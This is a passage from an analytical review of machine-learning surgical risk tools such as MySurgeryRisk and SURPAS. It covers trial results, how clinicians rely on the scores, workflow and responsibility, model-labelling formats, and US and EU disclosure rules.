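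The team had expected a more precise result. They calculated that 4,500 patients would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.07 in AUROC, assuming that clinicians who saw the predictions would be as accurate as the model, with an AUROC of 0.91. Those clinicians scored 0.793, and estimates of AUROC tend to be less precise at lower values. Given the width of the trial's interval, the chance of detecting a difference of 0.07 was only about one in three.

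Kidney injury was much more common, with 450 cases, and the result was nearly significant (P = 0.06). The best estimate is a gain of 0.046, smaller than the study's threshold, although the interval extends beyond it. The published conclusion that machine learning did not improve clinicians' performance is therefore too firm for kidney injury, where a modest improvement is more likely than none.

The models performed well in testing, so weak predictions probably don't explain the result. After the team retrained the models in February 2022, they had AUROCs of 0.91 for death and 0.90 for kidney injury on patients held back from training. The earlier kidney model, which the team used for the first part of the trial, had scored 0.80. Clinicians without the predictions scored only 0.688 for kidney injury, so even the earlier model's predictions should have helped them.

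The models may have done worse in use than on past records. If the kidney model had still scored 0.90, clinicians who agreed with it so closely would probably have scored well above 0.734 themselves. The five-point scale explains part of the gap because it puts patients with quite different percentages in the same category. The protocol included a plan to report each model's performance monthly, which would show whether the model itself had deteriorated.

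Another possibility is that clinicians already had most of the information the model could provide. Their predictions of death agreed fairly well with the model's even when they hadn't seen its output. But AUROCs of 0.780 and 0.688 left plenty of room for improvement, and other studies suggest gaps in clinicians' knowledge. In a pilot of SURPAS, the Colorado risk tool, surgeons predicted less accurately once a patient's risk rose above nominal rates, according to *The value of the “Surgical Risk Preoperative Assessment System” (SURPAS)*. A better estimate is most likely to change care for high-risk patients.

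The Boston study that the American College of Surgeons reported also suggests that a calculator contains information surgeons lack. DocCheck's *Dear surgeons, AI is smarter than you* reports 95% intervals of 0.63 to 0.78 for surgeons' intuition and 0.80 to 0.85 for the clinical data. These do not overlap, although more experienced surgeons judged risk better. Prior knowledge could explain why predictions fail to help a senior surgeon with a familiar operation, but it is less likely to explain why they failed to help 89 clinicians who were in another room, reviewing the records of patients they did not know.

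A poor display seems even less likely, because clinicians who had misunderstood or ignored the screen would not have moved their ratings so much closer to the model's. They may have understood the percentage but misread the explanation, or the list of contributing variables may have led them to adjust for a risk factor the model had already counted. A trial with a third group shown only the percentage could test this.

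*Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI* attributes the result to clinicians' anchoring on their own predictions. This fits the surgeons in Florida better than the clinicians in St. Louis, whose agreement with the model on kidney injury rose from 0.54 to 0.79. Anchoring may have limited how far the St. Louis clinicians moved toward the model's predictions, but they did not record an estimate before seeing those predictions, so nobody can calculate their weight of advice. The form did include a question about whether the display had changed their opinion, but people are not always good judges of that.

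### Telling good reliance from bad

When a clinician and a model disagree, it is often hard to tell which is wrong. In *The Cognitive Transaction*, Warner, Stucky and colleagues (2026) point out that an anaesthetist who disagrees with a prediction may have noticed something the model cannot use, such as the patient's manner or a subtle pattern familiar from thousands of earlier cases. They recommend interviewing clinicians about what they noticed at the moment of disagreement, instead of only counting how often they agree with the model.

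If a tool gives a patient a 5% risk of death, neither survival nor death shows that the prediction was wrong. The St. Louis team planned to convert each percentage into a yes-or-no prediction and repeat its analysis separately for correct and incorrect predictions. Because death is rare, nearly all the patients the model flags will survive, and they will make up most of the "incorrect" predictions. A clinician who took those flags seriously was not necessarily relying too much on the tool.

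Researchers could avoid this problem by introducing errors of a known size. They could calculate scores for past patients with complete records, then recalculate some after deleting an important result or replacing it with another patient's. Surgeons would see both unaltered and altered scores, with or without an explanation, and the researchers would measure weight of advice separately for each. A good explanation would lead surgeons to give more weight to unaltered scores and less to altered ones. Because the study would use past patients, the surgeons' answers would not affect anyone's care.

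Warner and colleagues also want studies to follow clinicians over many cases, because most research measures trust only once. They warn that someone who defers to a model and sees a good outcome may stop questioning it. When complications are rare, clinicians will usually see good outcomes. Suppose a tool estimates a 1% risk of death for each of 20 patients whose true risk is 4%. There is a 44% chance that all 20 survive, and a surgeon who had followed the tool each time would then have no reason to suspect it was wrong. When deaths are this rare, personal experience cannot quickly correct misplaced trust, so surgeons also need to see how the tool has performed across all of the hospital's patients.

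## Fit with clinical work, and who decides

A surgeon can understand a risk score and still have no use for it, because it arrives after the operation has been booked or takes too long to obtain. An explanation of the score also doesn't show how often the tool has been right about earlier patients, or who will be responsible for the decision if the tool is wrong about this one.

A survey from outside surgery suggests how much clinicians care about these other conditions. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments. It found that 79% agreed that understanding AI outputs increases trust, but only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. The researchers take the gap as a sign that trust depends on transparency. But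 a clinician can consistently agree that understanding AI would increase trust without agreeing that its insights are reliable now, and better explanations would not make an unreliable tool reliable.

The clinicians also rated six conditions for introducing AI on a five-point scale. Not disrupting their work had the highest average (4.47), ahead of good patient outcomes (4.35), clear recommendations (4.14) and training (3.91). The difference between the top two is small for 57 people. The clinicians more likely rated disruption highest because they expect staff to avoid a disruptive tool, however good it is, than because they value convenience above their patients' health. Everyone also rated transparency as important, but in a separate question, so the survey can't show whether they would give up transparency to avoid disruption, or accept disruption to get transparency.

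### A score at the right moment

The doctors Davidson and colleagues interviewed in Florida liked that MySurgeryRisk would fill in its own data. "This is something I could just have up on my desktop," one said. They thought it would be most valuable when they first assess a patient, before anyone books the operating room. Some also imagined checking it in the week or on the morning of the operation, in case something had changed.

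Lambert-Kerzner and colleagues report that one surgeon in the Colorado focus groups on SURPAS wanted to wait longer, because the surgeon thought that using the tool too far in advance would miss details that matter to the decision. Both views are reasonable. An early score can still change the plan, but it uses the record before anyone has corrected the medication list or ordered new tests. Since an automatic tool can recalculate without any typing, a hospital could show a provisional score at the first visit and an updated one later. The screen would need to show what had changed, or a rise from 8% to 14% would look like inconsistency.

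Emergency surgeons have much less time. For *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators*, Rosen, Bader and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 surgeons who take emergency calls in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. The interviewer began by asking how they make decisions, without mentioning calculators, to avoid exaggerating the calculators' importance. One surgeon described planning over the phone with a resident and never thinking to consult an app. Another said calculators take only a few minutes, but even that can feel prohibitive on a busy day. Rosen and colleagues conclude that the ideal calculator needs low "activation energy", meaning it should take very little effort to start using.

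Many of these surgeons felt they ought to use calculators more, but lack of time was not the only reason they didn't. If a patient will die without surgery, the surgeon may see no point in calculating the risk of operating. "If the risk calculator spit out 30%, what am I gonna do different?" one asked. Some preferred not to know, because a high number only makes a surgeon feel worse about an operation that has to go ahead. An automatic tool would remove the typing, but it would show the number even to surgeons who would rather not know it. That could still help the patient, since the surgeon can reserve an intensive care bed and prepare the family even when the operation is unavoidable.

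Saving effort can also make the data worse. Clinicians in Colorado wanted SURPAS to be "click neutral", so that using it would not add to the data they already enter. But they also asked the developers to remove the default values from its form, because these might bias the entries, and the developers did so. A form preset to "no sepsis" saves a click for most patients, but a hurried surgeon may leave it unchanged for a patient who has sepsis.

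Clinicians' preferences about alerts involve a similar compromise. In interviews, Darla and colleagues showed 11 clinicians two mock alerts about intravenous fluids. One proposed a change to the order for the clinician to approve, while the other made the change and let the clinician cancel it. Ten of the 11 preferred to approve the change first. The researchers warn that this design may work less well in practice, because busy staff can miss or ignore an optional alert.

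A surgical score that doctors must choose to open has the same weakness, because they will probably open it mainly for patients who already worry them. Interrupting the surgeon about every patient would be worse, since the Florida doctors feared that a tool without actionable predictions would feel like another alert. Showing the score in every patient's chart without interrupting anyone seems a better default, though staff may gradually stop noticing it.

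### Work for other people

A tool that saves the surgeon time can create work for someone else. *Assessing Health Care Professionals’ Perceptions of a New System in Clinical Workflows* (2026) reports on focus groups with five physicians, six nurses and three blood bank staff at Asan Medical Center in Seoul. They discussed a machine-learning tool that recommends how much blood to prepare for each chest operation. The hospital had not yet introduced the tool, so they were describing what they expected to happen.

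Their most frequent concern was extra checking. One participant explained that staff were used to a standard order of two or three units. If one patient needed eight and the next needed five, nurses might have to check with the prescribing doctor each time. The standard order was often wasteful, but it let everyone recognise an unusual request. With personalised orders, a nurse who sees a request for eight units can't tell whether it reflects a sound prediction or a typing error. If the hospital showed the tool's recommendation beside the doctor's order, nurses would need to ring only when the two differed.

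Both groups also expected the tool to help nurses and the blood bank forecast demand. A blood bank worker complained that doctors sometimes reserve far more blood than they need, which leaves little for emergencies. Opinions differed on whether the tool would save time overall. A trial could settle this by timing the work of nurses, blood bank staff and the doctors who place the orders.

Surgical risk tools could shift work in the same way. Ren and colleagues propose that a high-risk flag from the 2026 version of MySurgeryRisk should automatically trigger a consultation, for example with a geriatrician or a nutrition team. The flag for death picks out about 166 of every 1,000 patients, so a hospital that performs 1,000 major operations a year would have about three extra referrals a week from that flag, before counting the flags for kidney injury, ventilation and intensive care. The surgeon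 would have nothing more to do, but the clinics receiving the referrals would need enough staff to see the patients before their operations.

A prediction can also reach people who don't consider it their job to act on it. Øvrebotten, Hovland and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare professionals’ perspectives on the utility of chronic postsurgical pain prediction profiles*, held seven focus groups with 39 staff at two Norwegian hospital trusts. Three were surgeons and the rest were nursing staff. Anaesthetists were invited but couldn't attend because of clinical work. The groups discussed a planned tool to predict chronic pain after surgery, defined as pain that lasts more than three months.

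Many of the nurses said that they deal with the "here and now". One said that patients "just disappear, and we don't know what happens" after discharge. If a recovery-unit nurse sees a prediction about pain three months later, someone else will be treating the patient by then. But participants also named things they could do for a patient they knew was at high risk, such as arranging an epidural or starting certain drugs earlier. They may have needed a specific task more than a better explanation of the risk.

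Some participants objected to any adjustment of pain relief to predicted risk. "We're supposed to treat everyone the same," one nurse said. A hospital can partly meet this objection by giving everyone adequate pain relief and offering high-risk patients something extra. But if there are too few anaesthetists to place all the epidurals, favouring high-risk patients means some others won't get one, and the hospital would have to justify that openly.

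### Comparing predictions with what happened

The Florida doctors' most common suggestion for a new feature was a personal dashboard comparing the complications MySurgeryRisk predicted for their patients with those that occurred. Clinicians in Colorado also asked for feedback on complications. This is a good request because feedback can show a surgeon which scores to trust. Suppose 100 patients were given a kidney injury risk near 20% and 19 developed it, while 100 were given a pneumonia risk near 20% and only 8 developed it. The surgeon would have reason to trust the kidney scores and to treat the pneumonia scores as too high. A chart of the variables contributing to each score could not have shown this difference.

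Checking the tool against one surgeon's results is difficult because each surgeon has few patients and serious complications are rare. *Profiling individual surgeon performance* analysed 39,976 operations by 197 surgeons, or about 200 each. Suppose a surgeon compares MySurgeryRisk's predictions with the outcomes of 200 patients. Suppose also that the average predicted risks are close to the actual rates in the 2026 study, but the true risks for this surgeon's patients are twice those predicted. The table shows how often the surgeon would see no more cases than predicted, and so have no reason to doubt the tool.

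| Outcome | Predicted risk | Cases predicted in 200 patients | Cases expected at twice the risk | Chance of seeing no more than predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 1% | 2 | 4 | 24% |
| Mechanical ventilation | 5% | 10 | 20 | About 1% |
| Acute kidney injury | 7% | 14 | 28 | About 0.2% |

The surgeon would almost certainly see the error for kidney injury in their own record but could easily miss it for death. The record could also make an accurate tool look much too optimistic. Even if the predicted 1% risk of death were exactly right, there would be a 14% chance of four or more deaths among the 200 patients.

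Many surgeons perform far fewer than 200 operations of one kind. *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons*, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, gives typical yearly numbers of about 100 for heart surgery and 10 for bowel cancer surgery. It warns that such low volumes lead to "false complacency". A surgeon whose bowel cancer patients each had a one in ten risk of dying would still have a 35% chance of a year with no deaths.

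A real mismatch also has several possible causes. A surgeon who sees 28 kidney injuries when the tool predicted 14 can be fairly sure that the difference is not due to chance. But the tool may underestimate the risk for everyone, this surgeon's patients may be sicker in ways the record does not capture, or the surgeon's care may be worse than average. The Florida doctors described the dashboard as feedback on their own performance, but the same figures could equally reflect errors in the tool. Without comparing surgeons, nobody could tell whether the problem lay with the tool or with the surgeon's performance.

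The American College of Surgeons' *Coming next month in JACS and online now* (2018) describes a study of a statewide surgical collaborative, which found that low case numbers and small differences between surgeons may limit the value of NSQIP outcomes for profiling individuals. The study suggests exploring other measures, such as patients' experience and assessments of technical skill.

Acting on a prediction can make it look wrong. If a surgeon sees a 30% risk of kidney injury, stops a harmful drug and prevents the injury, the dashboard shows a high-risk patient who had no complication. After many such cases, the surgeon might conclude that the tool overestimates risk and stop acting on its warnings. The dashboard should therefore record what the team did in response to a high score. This record would not prove that the response prevented anything, but it would at least stop surgeons from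 treating every uneventful recovery as a false alarm.

Hospitals could give surgeons a more dependable guide to the tool's accuracy by pooling results. Twenty surgeons with 200 patients each would have 4,000 in total, and the tool would predict 40 deaths among them. If the true risk implied around 80 deaths, the pooled results would almost certainly show the discrepancy. A personal dashboard could show the pooled results first and the surgeon's own below, with a range for how much the surgeon's results might vary by chance. To include outcomes after discharge, the hospital would also have to find out what happened to the patients, which the Norwegian nurses said they never learn.

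### What surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses need

The professions use predictions at different points in a patient's care, which probably explains much of the difference in what they ask for. Surgeons in Florida and Pennsylvania mostly discussed whether and how to operate and what to tell the patient. Nurses in Seoul and Norway were more concerned with carrying out orders and the hours after surgery.

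There is less evidence on anaesthetists, who made up only 4 of the 20 Florida doctors. *Attitudes of Anesthesiologists toward Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* (Henckert, Malorgio and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 anaesthetists at two German hospitals, 17 of them residents, who were asked which predictions would be most useful. Of the 92 statements in their answers, 36 were about changes in vital signs and only 14 were about estimates of a patient's overall risk. This may be because a warning of falling blood pressure is immediately useful in the operating room, where they work. But the interviewers had just shown them examples of AI in anaesthesia, which may have influenced their answers.

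Surgeons also depend on anaesthetists' assessments. One Florida surgeon read the risk scores in her anaesthesia colleagues' notes rather than calculating them herself, and a resident said that surgeons "rely a lot" on anaesthetists to say whether a patient can survive an operation. If the hospital gave a new tool only to surgeons, the two professions might work from different numbers. Another resident wanted partly separate displays, showing anaesthetists the risks during the operation and primary care doctors the risks after discharge. Separate displays would work as long as everyone could see the same underlying predictions.

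The professions seem to agree on several points. Doctors in Florida and Pennsylvania and the mixed groups in Seoul all wanted the tool to take its data from the record automatically. Surgeons in Florida and doctors and nurses at Emory raised doubts about the quality of those data. Rosen and colleagues found no overall differences by specialty, experience or type of hospital among their 20 surgeons, though they could easily have missed some in a group that small.

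The apparent differences between professions are also uncertain, because each study concerned a different tool. The Norwegian nurses' short horizon may have had as much to do with chronic pain as with nursing. Øvrebotten and colleagues say anaesthetists in the same hospitals have an equally short period of responsibility, but no anaesthetist took part in the groups to confirm this. The Seoul researchers had doctors and nurses discuss the same tool, but they counted opinions by focus group rather than by profession. A better study would show one surgical risk tool to all three professions at the same hospital and report each profession's answers separately.

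### Estimating risk and recommending surgery

The Florida doctors welcomed risk estimates but did not want MySurgeryRisk to recommend whether to operate. "That feels icky to me… that has to be up to the provider," one said. They have good reason to object, because the model has no information about how much the patient stands to gain or what the patient is willing to go through. Whether a 20% risk of a long stay on a ventilator is worth taking depends on both.

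Some of the Pennsylvania surgeons wanted more than an estimate. One thought it might be useful for a calculator to indicate whether a patient with a particular set of illnesses would do better with or without surgery. Emergency surgeons often have to choose between operating and another treatment, such as antibiotics for an infection. However, working in emergency surgery may not fully explain the contrast with the Florida participants, because five of them were also acute care surgeons.

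The two groups may disagree less than it seems. A tool could estimate a 12% risk of death with surgery and 18% without it, and leave the doctor and patient to choose. A patient might still reasonably refuse the operation to avoid ending up in a nursing home. Such a tool would give the Pennsylvania surgeon the comparison while staying within the limit set by the Florida group. But it would require good data on similar patients who did not have surgery, which surgical records lack.

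Surgeons can use a bare estimate almost as a recommendation. Several in Pennsylvania described using risk calculators as leverage once they had made up their minds. "If you want to stack the deck against surgery, you can use [risk calculators]," one said. Another used them to talk patients out of operations they did not need, and one participant admitted to using them "as I please". Showing a patient an accurate number is honest, and it may spare an 84-year-old a pointless hernia repair. But a surgeon who opens the calculator only when it is likely to support a decision already made gives patients a one-sided picture.

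An automatic score for every patient would make such selective use harder, because the number would be in the record whether or not it suited the surgeon. The score could also give more influence to people with less authority. A Norwegian intensive care nurse complained that doctors prescribe a preset package of painkillers and tell nurses to make it work. The nurse thought a high-risk profile might lead doctors to choose more carefully. Nurses could then use the profile to question a doctor's order, much as surgeons use a calculator to persuade patients.

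Better estimates may not change many decisions about whether to operate. Rosen and colleagues cite an experiment in which some surgeons received calculated risks along with a written case. Those surgeons judged the risk more accurately and varied less, but they were no more or less likely to recommend surgery. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that surgeons will let a calculated risk decide for them, but disappointing for developers who hope that better estimates will prevent unwise operations. The estimates could still improve decisions about intensive care or preparation for surgery.

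### Responsibility for following or overriding a score

One of the German anaesthetists described the dilemma of rejecting an AI recommendation: "What if the patient then dies?" The doctor would have to ask whether following it would have been better, and whether doctors should always follow the AI. In Seoul, at least four of the six people in one focus group said that the ordering physician must make the final check and take responsibility for the order. Nobody in the other group raised the point. A nurse practitioner at Emory said that staff should be able to override any tool meant to support them.

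The main argument for leaving responsibility with the clinician is that only the clinician can examine the patient, ask about missing history and find out what the patient wants. Patients and families also know whom to ask about a decision if the clinician is responsible for it. If clinicians could blame the software, they would have less reason to question a score that looked wrong.

The argument against holding clinicians responsible for a tool's errors is that they would have to answer for mistakes they could not detect. For instance, if a tool silently replaces a transferred patient's missing albumin result with a normal value, the surgeon has no particular reason to doubt the score. The developers chose how to handle the gap, and the hospital chose to use the tool. If the screen shows that albumin is missing, the surgeon bears more of the responsibility for not ordering a test. It therefore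 seems fairest to hold clinicians responsible for how they use the information they have, and developers and hospitals for errors that the display hides.

Clinicians worry about being blamed whatever the score. Surgeons and administrators in Colorado asked how a patient would react to a complication after hearing that the risk was low. One patient in the same study predicted the complaint: "You told me [my risk] was… one [percent]." Some surgeons feared that insurers would use a high score to challenge a planned operation. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, surgeons saw calculators as protection against lawsuits, and one described putting the result in the patient's record to show that the conversation had taken place. These expectations do not show how courts or insurers would treat a score.

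Even so, such expectations could influence care. If a surgeon operates despite a 30% predicted risk of death and the patient dies, the decision may look reckless, although 70 of 100 such patients would survive. If the surgeon declines to operate and the patient dies of the disease two months later, that decision will look prudent because of the score, even if surgery offered the better chance of survival. A surgeon worried about blame would therefore tend to turn down high-risk patients, including some who would have benefited.

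A short note made at the time would help others judge the decision fairly. It could give the score and the surgeon's reason for departing from it, such as "walks two miles a day" or "patient accepts the risk to avoid losing the leg". But it would mean more typing, which clinicians have said they do not want. If the software requires a reason every time, many will enter "clinical judgement" to get past the screen. Hospitals could ask for a reason only when the disagreement changes the plan, for instance when a surgeon cancels a consultation that the tool triggered.

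Leaving the final decision to clinicians protects patients only if clinicians can still judge risk for themselves. One anaesthetist interviewed by Henckert and colleagues feared that "the forward thinking you need as an anesthesiologist can be lost", and another imagined being helpless when the system failed. Hospitals could guard against this by having trainees record their own risk estimate for some patients before seeing the AI's. They could later compare both estimates with what happened, pooling results across trainees because each would see few complications.

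## Turning the requirements into labels, reports and rules

Clinicians can take responsibility for how they use a score only if somebody has told them what it is based on. Much of this information, such as the training cohort and the definition of kidney injury, is the same for every patient, so developers can write it down once.

A breast cancer tool called INFLUENCE shows what can happen when users miss this information. Its developers designed it to estimate the risk that cancer returns after a patient has completed treatment. Others used it to guide the choice of initial treatment, and it produced inadequate recommendations (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*). A label saying "only for patients who have finished treatment" might have prevented this if users had read it.

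### Model cards, Model Facts and TRIPOD+AI

Google introduced the model card, a one- or two-page record of a model's training data, intended uses and performance, written mainly by developers for other developers. Sendak and colleagues adapted the idea for clinicians, borrowing from the fact boxes that explain a drug's benefits and risks. Their version, Model Facts, adds directions on when and when not to use a model's output.

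TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for researchers reporting how they built or tested a prediction model. Journals often require it, so its first readers are editors and other researchers.

| | Model card | Model Facts | TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fills it in | Developers | Developers, ideally with clinicians | Researchers publishing a study |
| Intended reader | Other developers | Clinicians using the tool | Editors, researchers, readers of the paper |
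| Input variables | No fixed list | Types of data, such as laboratory results | Each variable, and how and when staff measured it |
| Data source | Training and test data | Place and dates of the training data | Source, dates and rules for including patients |
| Outcome definition | No set entry | Outcome and time window | Definition, time window and method of assessment |

Developers can fill in any of these honestly and still tell a surgeon very little. For example, the definition "acute kidney injury within seven days" leaves out how the developers chose the baseline creatinine.

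A reporting guideline can also describe a study more precisely than the article does. Ren and colleagues used the original 2015 TRIPOD guideline, not the AI version, and classified their 2026 study of MySurgeryRisk as type 2b. This category covers studies that split one dataset non-randomly, such as by date, and TRIPOD places it between internal and external validation. That describes the study better than either of the article's conflicting statements about external validation, but few surgeons will know what "type 2b" means.

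### What eight clinicians and eight AI experts wanted

Mingels and colleagues showed all three formats to eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce AI in health care. The clinicians worked in internal medicine, oncology, gastroenterology, cardiology and radiology, so the study provides no direct evidence about surgeons or anaesthetists. One researcher had filled in each document for the same model, and participants commented on one before seeing the next.

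Both groups wanted doctors to be able to compare their own patient with the patients in the training data. They asked where those patients came from, how many there were and whom the developers had left out. Participants liked the first page of Model Facts best and the model card least, but the Model Facts example lacked the number of patients and the exclusions. Participants found both in the TRIPOD+AI example. One clinician would choose TRIPOD+AI for background and Model Facts for use in the clinic.

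These preferences are weak evidence about which format works best. One example used bullet points, another prose and another a table, so participants may have been judging the layout as much as the content. They all saw the documents in the same order, and nobody tested whether they understood what they read. Mingels and colleagues cite a study by Frey and colleagues in which readers did not understand the performance table in Model Facts. One of the Dutch clinicians could work out what each performance measure meant but said they "can't immediately say whether it's good or not".

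Readers can agree that an entry is important but understand it differently. The AI experts stressed "class imbalance" before they saw the TRIPOD+AI example, while the clinicians recognised its importance when they read it. The term usually means that one outcome is much rarer than another, but one clinician took it as a reason to ask whether a model built only on patients with one stage of cancer spread would suit a patient at another stage. That is a good question, though a developer could fill in the entry correctly without answering it.

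The two groups differed in what they wanted to know about performance. Clinicians wanted measures such as sensitivity and specificity at the threshold they would use to make a decision, and guidance on when a result was good enough to act on. The experts wanted to add an uncertainty band so that doctors could recognise unusual patients for whom the model might be unreliable. One expert admitted that developers often try to get the AUROC "as high as possible" for the whole population. A label could include both kinds of information, but it would soon be longer than the single page that clinicians liked.

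They disagreed more sharply about patients outside a model's intended population. Some experts thought the software should refuse to make a prediction for them. Clinicians were divided, and some wanted to decide for themselves. One pointed out that some 72-year-olds function better than people in their 60s.

The clinician is right about patients, but a doctor cannot tell from a patient's fitness how a model will behave outside its training data. A boosted-tree model trained only on people under 70 would treat a 72-year-old like the oldest patients in that group. This may be harmless at 72 but would probably be a serious mistake at 95. Showing the score with a specific warning would leave the decision with the doctor, though the clinicians doubted that colleagues would read pop-ups.

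The experts also said that the limitations section is often vague because developers without much clinical background find it hard to judge which limitations matter. The experts therefore wanted clinicians to help write it. The Florida doctors have already done some of this work for surgical tools by pointing out that MySurgeryRisk had been trained only on data from people who had surgery.

### The American disclosure rule and its repeal

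The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the American health department, certifies electronic health record software. Its final rule of October 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, describes the certification programme as voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. An earlier rule, HTI-1, required software companies in the programme to disclose information about predictive tools.

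Since January 2025, certified software that offers such a tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule's repeal, lists what they cover, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended population, known risks and training data, and how developers validated it and would monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that users must get the information in plain language, on the screen or through a link.

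These attributes cover data sources better than inputs or outcomes. In the HIMSS summary, the entries about inputs concern demographic data, social circumstances and assessments of health status, so a developer could apparently comply without telling a surgeon that the model uses creatinine. The developer must also describe the tool's output, but "probability of acute kidney injury" might be enough, without a definition of what counts as an injury.

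ONC has repealed the requirement through a rule known as HTI-5. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), so the source attributes are still in the regulations in early December. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that companies will also no longer have to keep the attributes up to date or apply risk management to their predictive tools as a condition of certification.

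Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of those who commented on the repeal opposed removing the label. In its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposal, ONC had planned to abolish 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, but it eventually abolished 14. It dropped many of the other repeals it had planned but still removed the label.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination. The health department expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, so this figure does not show what the labels cost.

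HTI-1 may never have applied to a tool that a hospital built for itself. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide to AI governance, argues that such a hospital is effectively the developer and must provide all 31 attributes. This seems to stretch the rule, which set conditions for companies seeking certification. A university using its own MySurgeryRisk model would still have good reason to publish the same information, because its surgeons need it as much as surgeons elsewhere do.

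### What the FDA and the European Union require

The argument that the FDA will look after safety works only for tools it regulates. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

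The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in guidance it finalised in 2022 and revised in January 2026. The 2022 version generally treated software that calculates a patient's risk of a specific condition as a device. It also recommended that developers describe the required inputs, the underlying data and the validation results in plain language, and that the software flag missing or unexpected values for the individual patient. That would meet one of the Florida doctors' requests. However, guidance does not bind developers, and the 2026 revision relaxed the agency's approach to some software that offers a single recommendation.

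According to *Nonalgorithmic*, many decision-support tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's device review. After 28 December, the rule against discrimination will be the only federal safeguard left for those tools. The rule may lead a hospital to ask whether a score works equally well for Black and white patients, but it will not give surgeons the developers' definition of pneumonia.

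The European Union's AI Act formally requires more. Companies that supply high-risk AI must provide instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks, input data and, where appropriate, training data. As adopted in 2024, the Act counts AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an independent safety assessment, which would include many surgical risk tools.

The 2024 text applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028. With either date, a European hospital choosing a risk tool in December 2026 cannot yet rely on them. The instructions are for the "deployer", which for a surgical tool would usually be the hospital, not the individual surgeon. The Act also promotes AI literacy among staff, and Mingels and colleagues think their findings could help hospitals decide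 what to teach.

### A label for MySurgeryRisk

The following label uses the facts that Ren and colleagues published about the 2026 model.

| Entry | MySurgeryRisk, 2026 version |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Identifying high-risk patients before major surgery, discussing risk, planning intensive care |
| Predicts | Intensive care admission, mechanical ventilation, acute kidney injury, death in hospital |
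| Training cohort | 358,216 operations on adults in a network of 14 Florida institutions; the full dataset runs from 2012 to 2023 |
| Left out | Outpatients; for kidney injury, patients with end-stage kidney disease; all but the largest operation in each admission |
| Inputs | 99 variables from the health record, including diagnoses, medication and laboratory results; not smoking, type of anaesthesia or surgeon |
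| Blank entries | Median for numbers; a "missing" category for the rest |
| Tested on | 97,532 later operations in the same network; no outside hospital |
| High-risk flag | Predicted risk of about 9% for intensive care, 4% for ventilation, 10% for kidney injury, 1% for death |
| Less reliable for | Transferred patients, severe metabolic disturbances, minor procedures with intensive monitoring |
| Updates | Planned once a year |

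Most of this fits on one page, and some entries would affect how a surgeon uses the score. For example, the developers kept only the largest operation from each admission, so a surgeon planning a second, smaller operation during the same stay would be using the model for a kind of case the developers excluded.

The label still lacks a warning against using the score to decide whether to operate. Ren and colleagues do not give one, although their data include only patients who had surgery. They advise only that such tools supplement clinical intuition in complex cases or where data are poor. A surgeon helping to write the label would probably have added the warning, which supports the experts' argument for writing the limitations together.

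| What clinicians ask | Can they find out from the label? |
|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | Yes |
| Has anyone tested it at a hospital like mine? | Partly: it gives no results for individual hospitals |
| Which variables does it use? | Partly: the full list is in the article's supplement |
| Does "ventilation" mean an hour or two days? | Partly: there is no 48-hour minimum, but the exact rule is in the supplement |
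| What happens if a result is missing? | Yes, but not whether this patient has one missing |
| What happens if a result is old? | No |
| Which procedure does it use before the operation has taken place? | No |
| Why is this patient's score high? | No |
| What would happen without surgery? | No |

The procedure is the model's most influential variable, so the question about it matters. Ren and colleagues identified past operations from procedure codes, which hospitals normally assign for billing after an operation. A surgeon in clinic has only a planned procedure, and the plan may change. If the tool calculates a score for keyhole surgery and the surgeon later has to switch to open surgery, that score was for a different operation.

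Old laboratory results are a harder problem for any label. The main text of the 2026 article gives no maximum age for them. The developers could add one, such as the one-year limit in the 2022 version, but a surgeon would still not know how the limit affects a particular patient.

Suppose a tool ignores test results more than a year old when it calculates a score, and Mr. Jones from the Florida sessions had a blood test 11 months before his clinic visit. The tool would use that result at the visit. If it recalculated his score on the morning of surgery six weeks later, it would replace the result with the median of other patients. His predicted risk could change even though nothing about him had. The label can explain the rule, but only the screen with his score can show that his result has expired.

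### Whether anyone will read the label

ONC's claim that clinicians rarely opened the labels is plausible. The Dutch clinicians expected colleagues to ignore or forget disclaimers, and several doubted that they or their colleagues would have time to read about a model. A surgeon with a full clinic has little reason to reread a description of the patients used to train a model before seeing each new patient.

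Nonalgorithmic replies that the main readers were always the hospital teams that buy and oversee software. Someone close to MySurgeryRisk probably wrote the essay, since it presents a newsletter by Azra Bihorac, who helped develop the tool, as its own weekly edition. HTI-1 lends the argument some support, because the criterion in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) required software to let "a limited set of identified users" activate predictive tools. If a few people decide which tools everyone else will see, they need the label most.

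Low use during care is therefore poor evidence that the labels had no value. A committee member might open a label once, learn that nobody had tested the tool on emergency patients, and reject the tool, but usage records would show only a single opening. Nonalgorithmic also provides no evidence that committees read the labels or chose better tools because of them.

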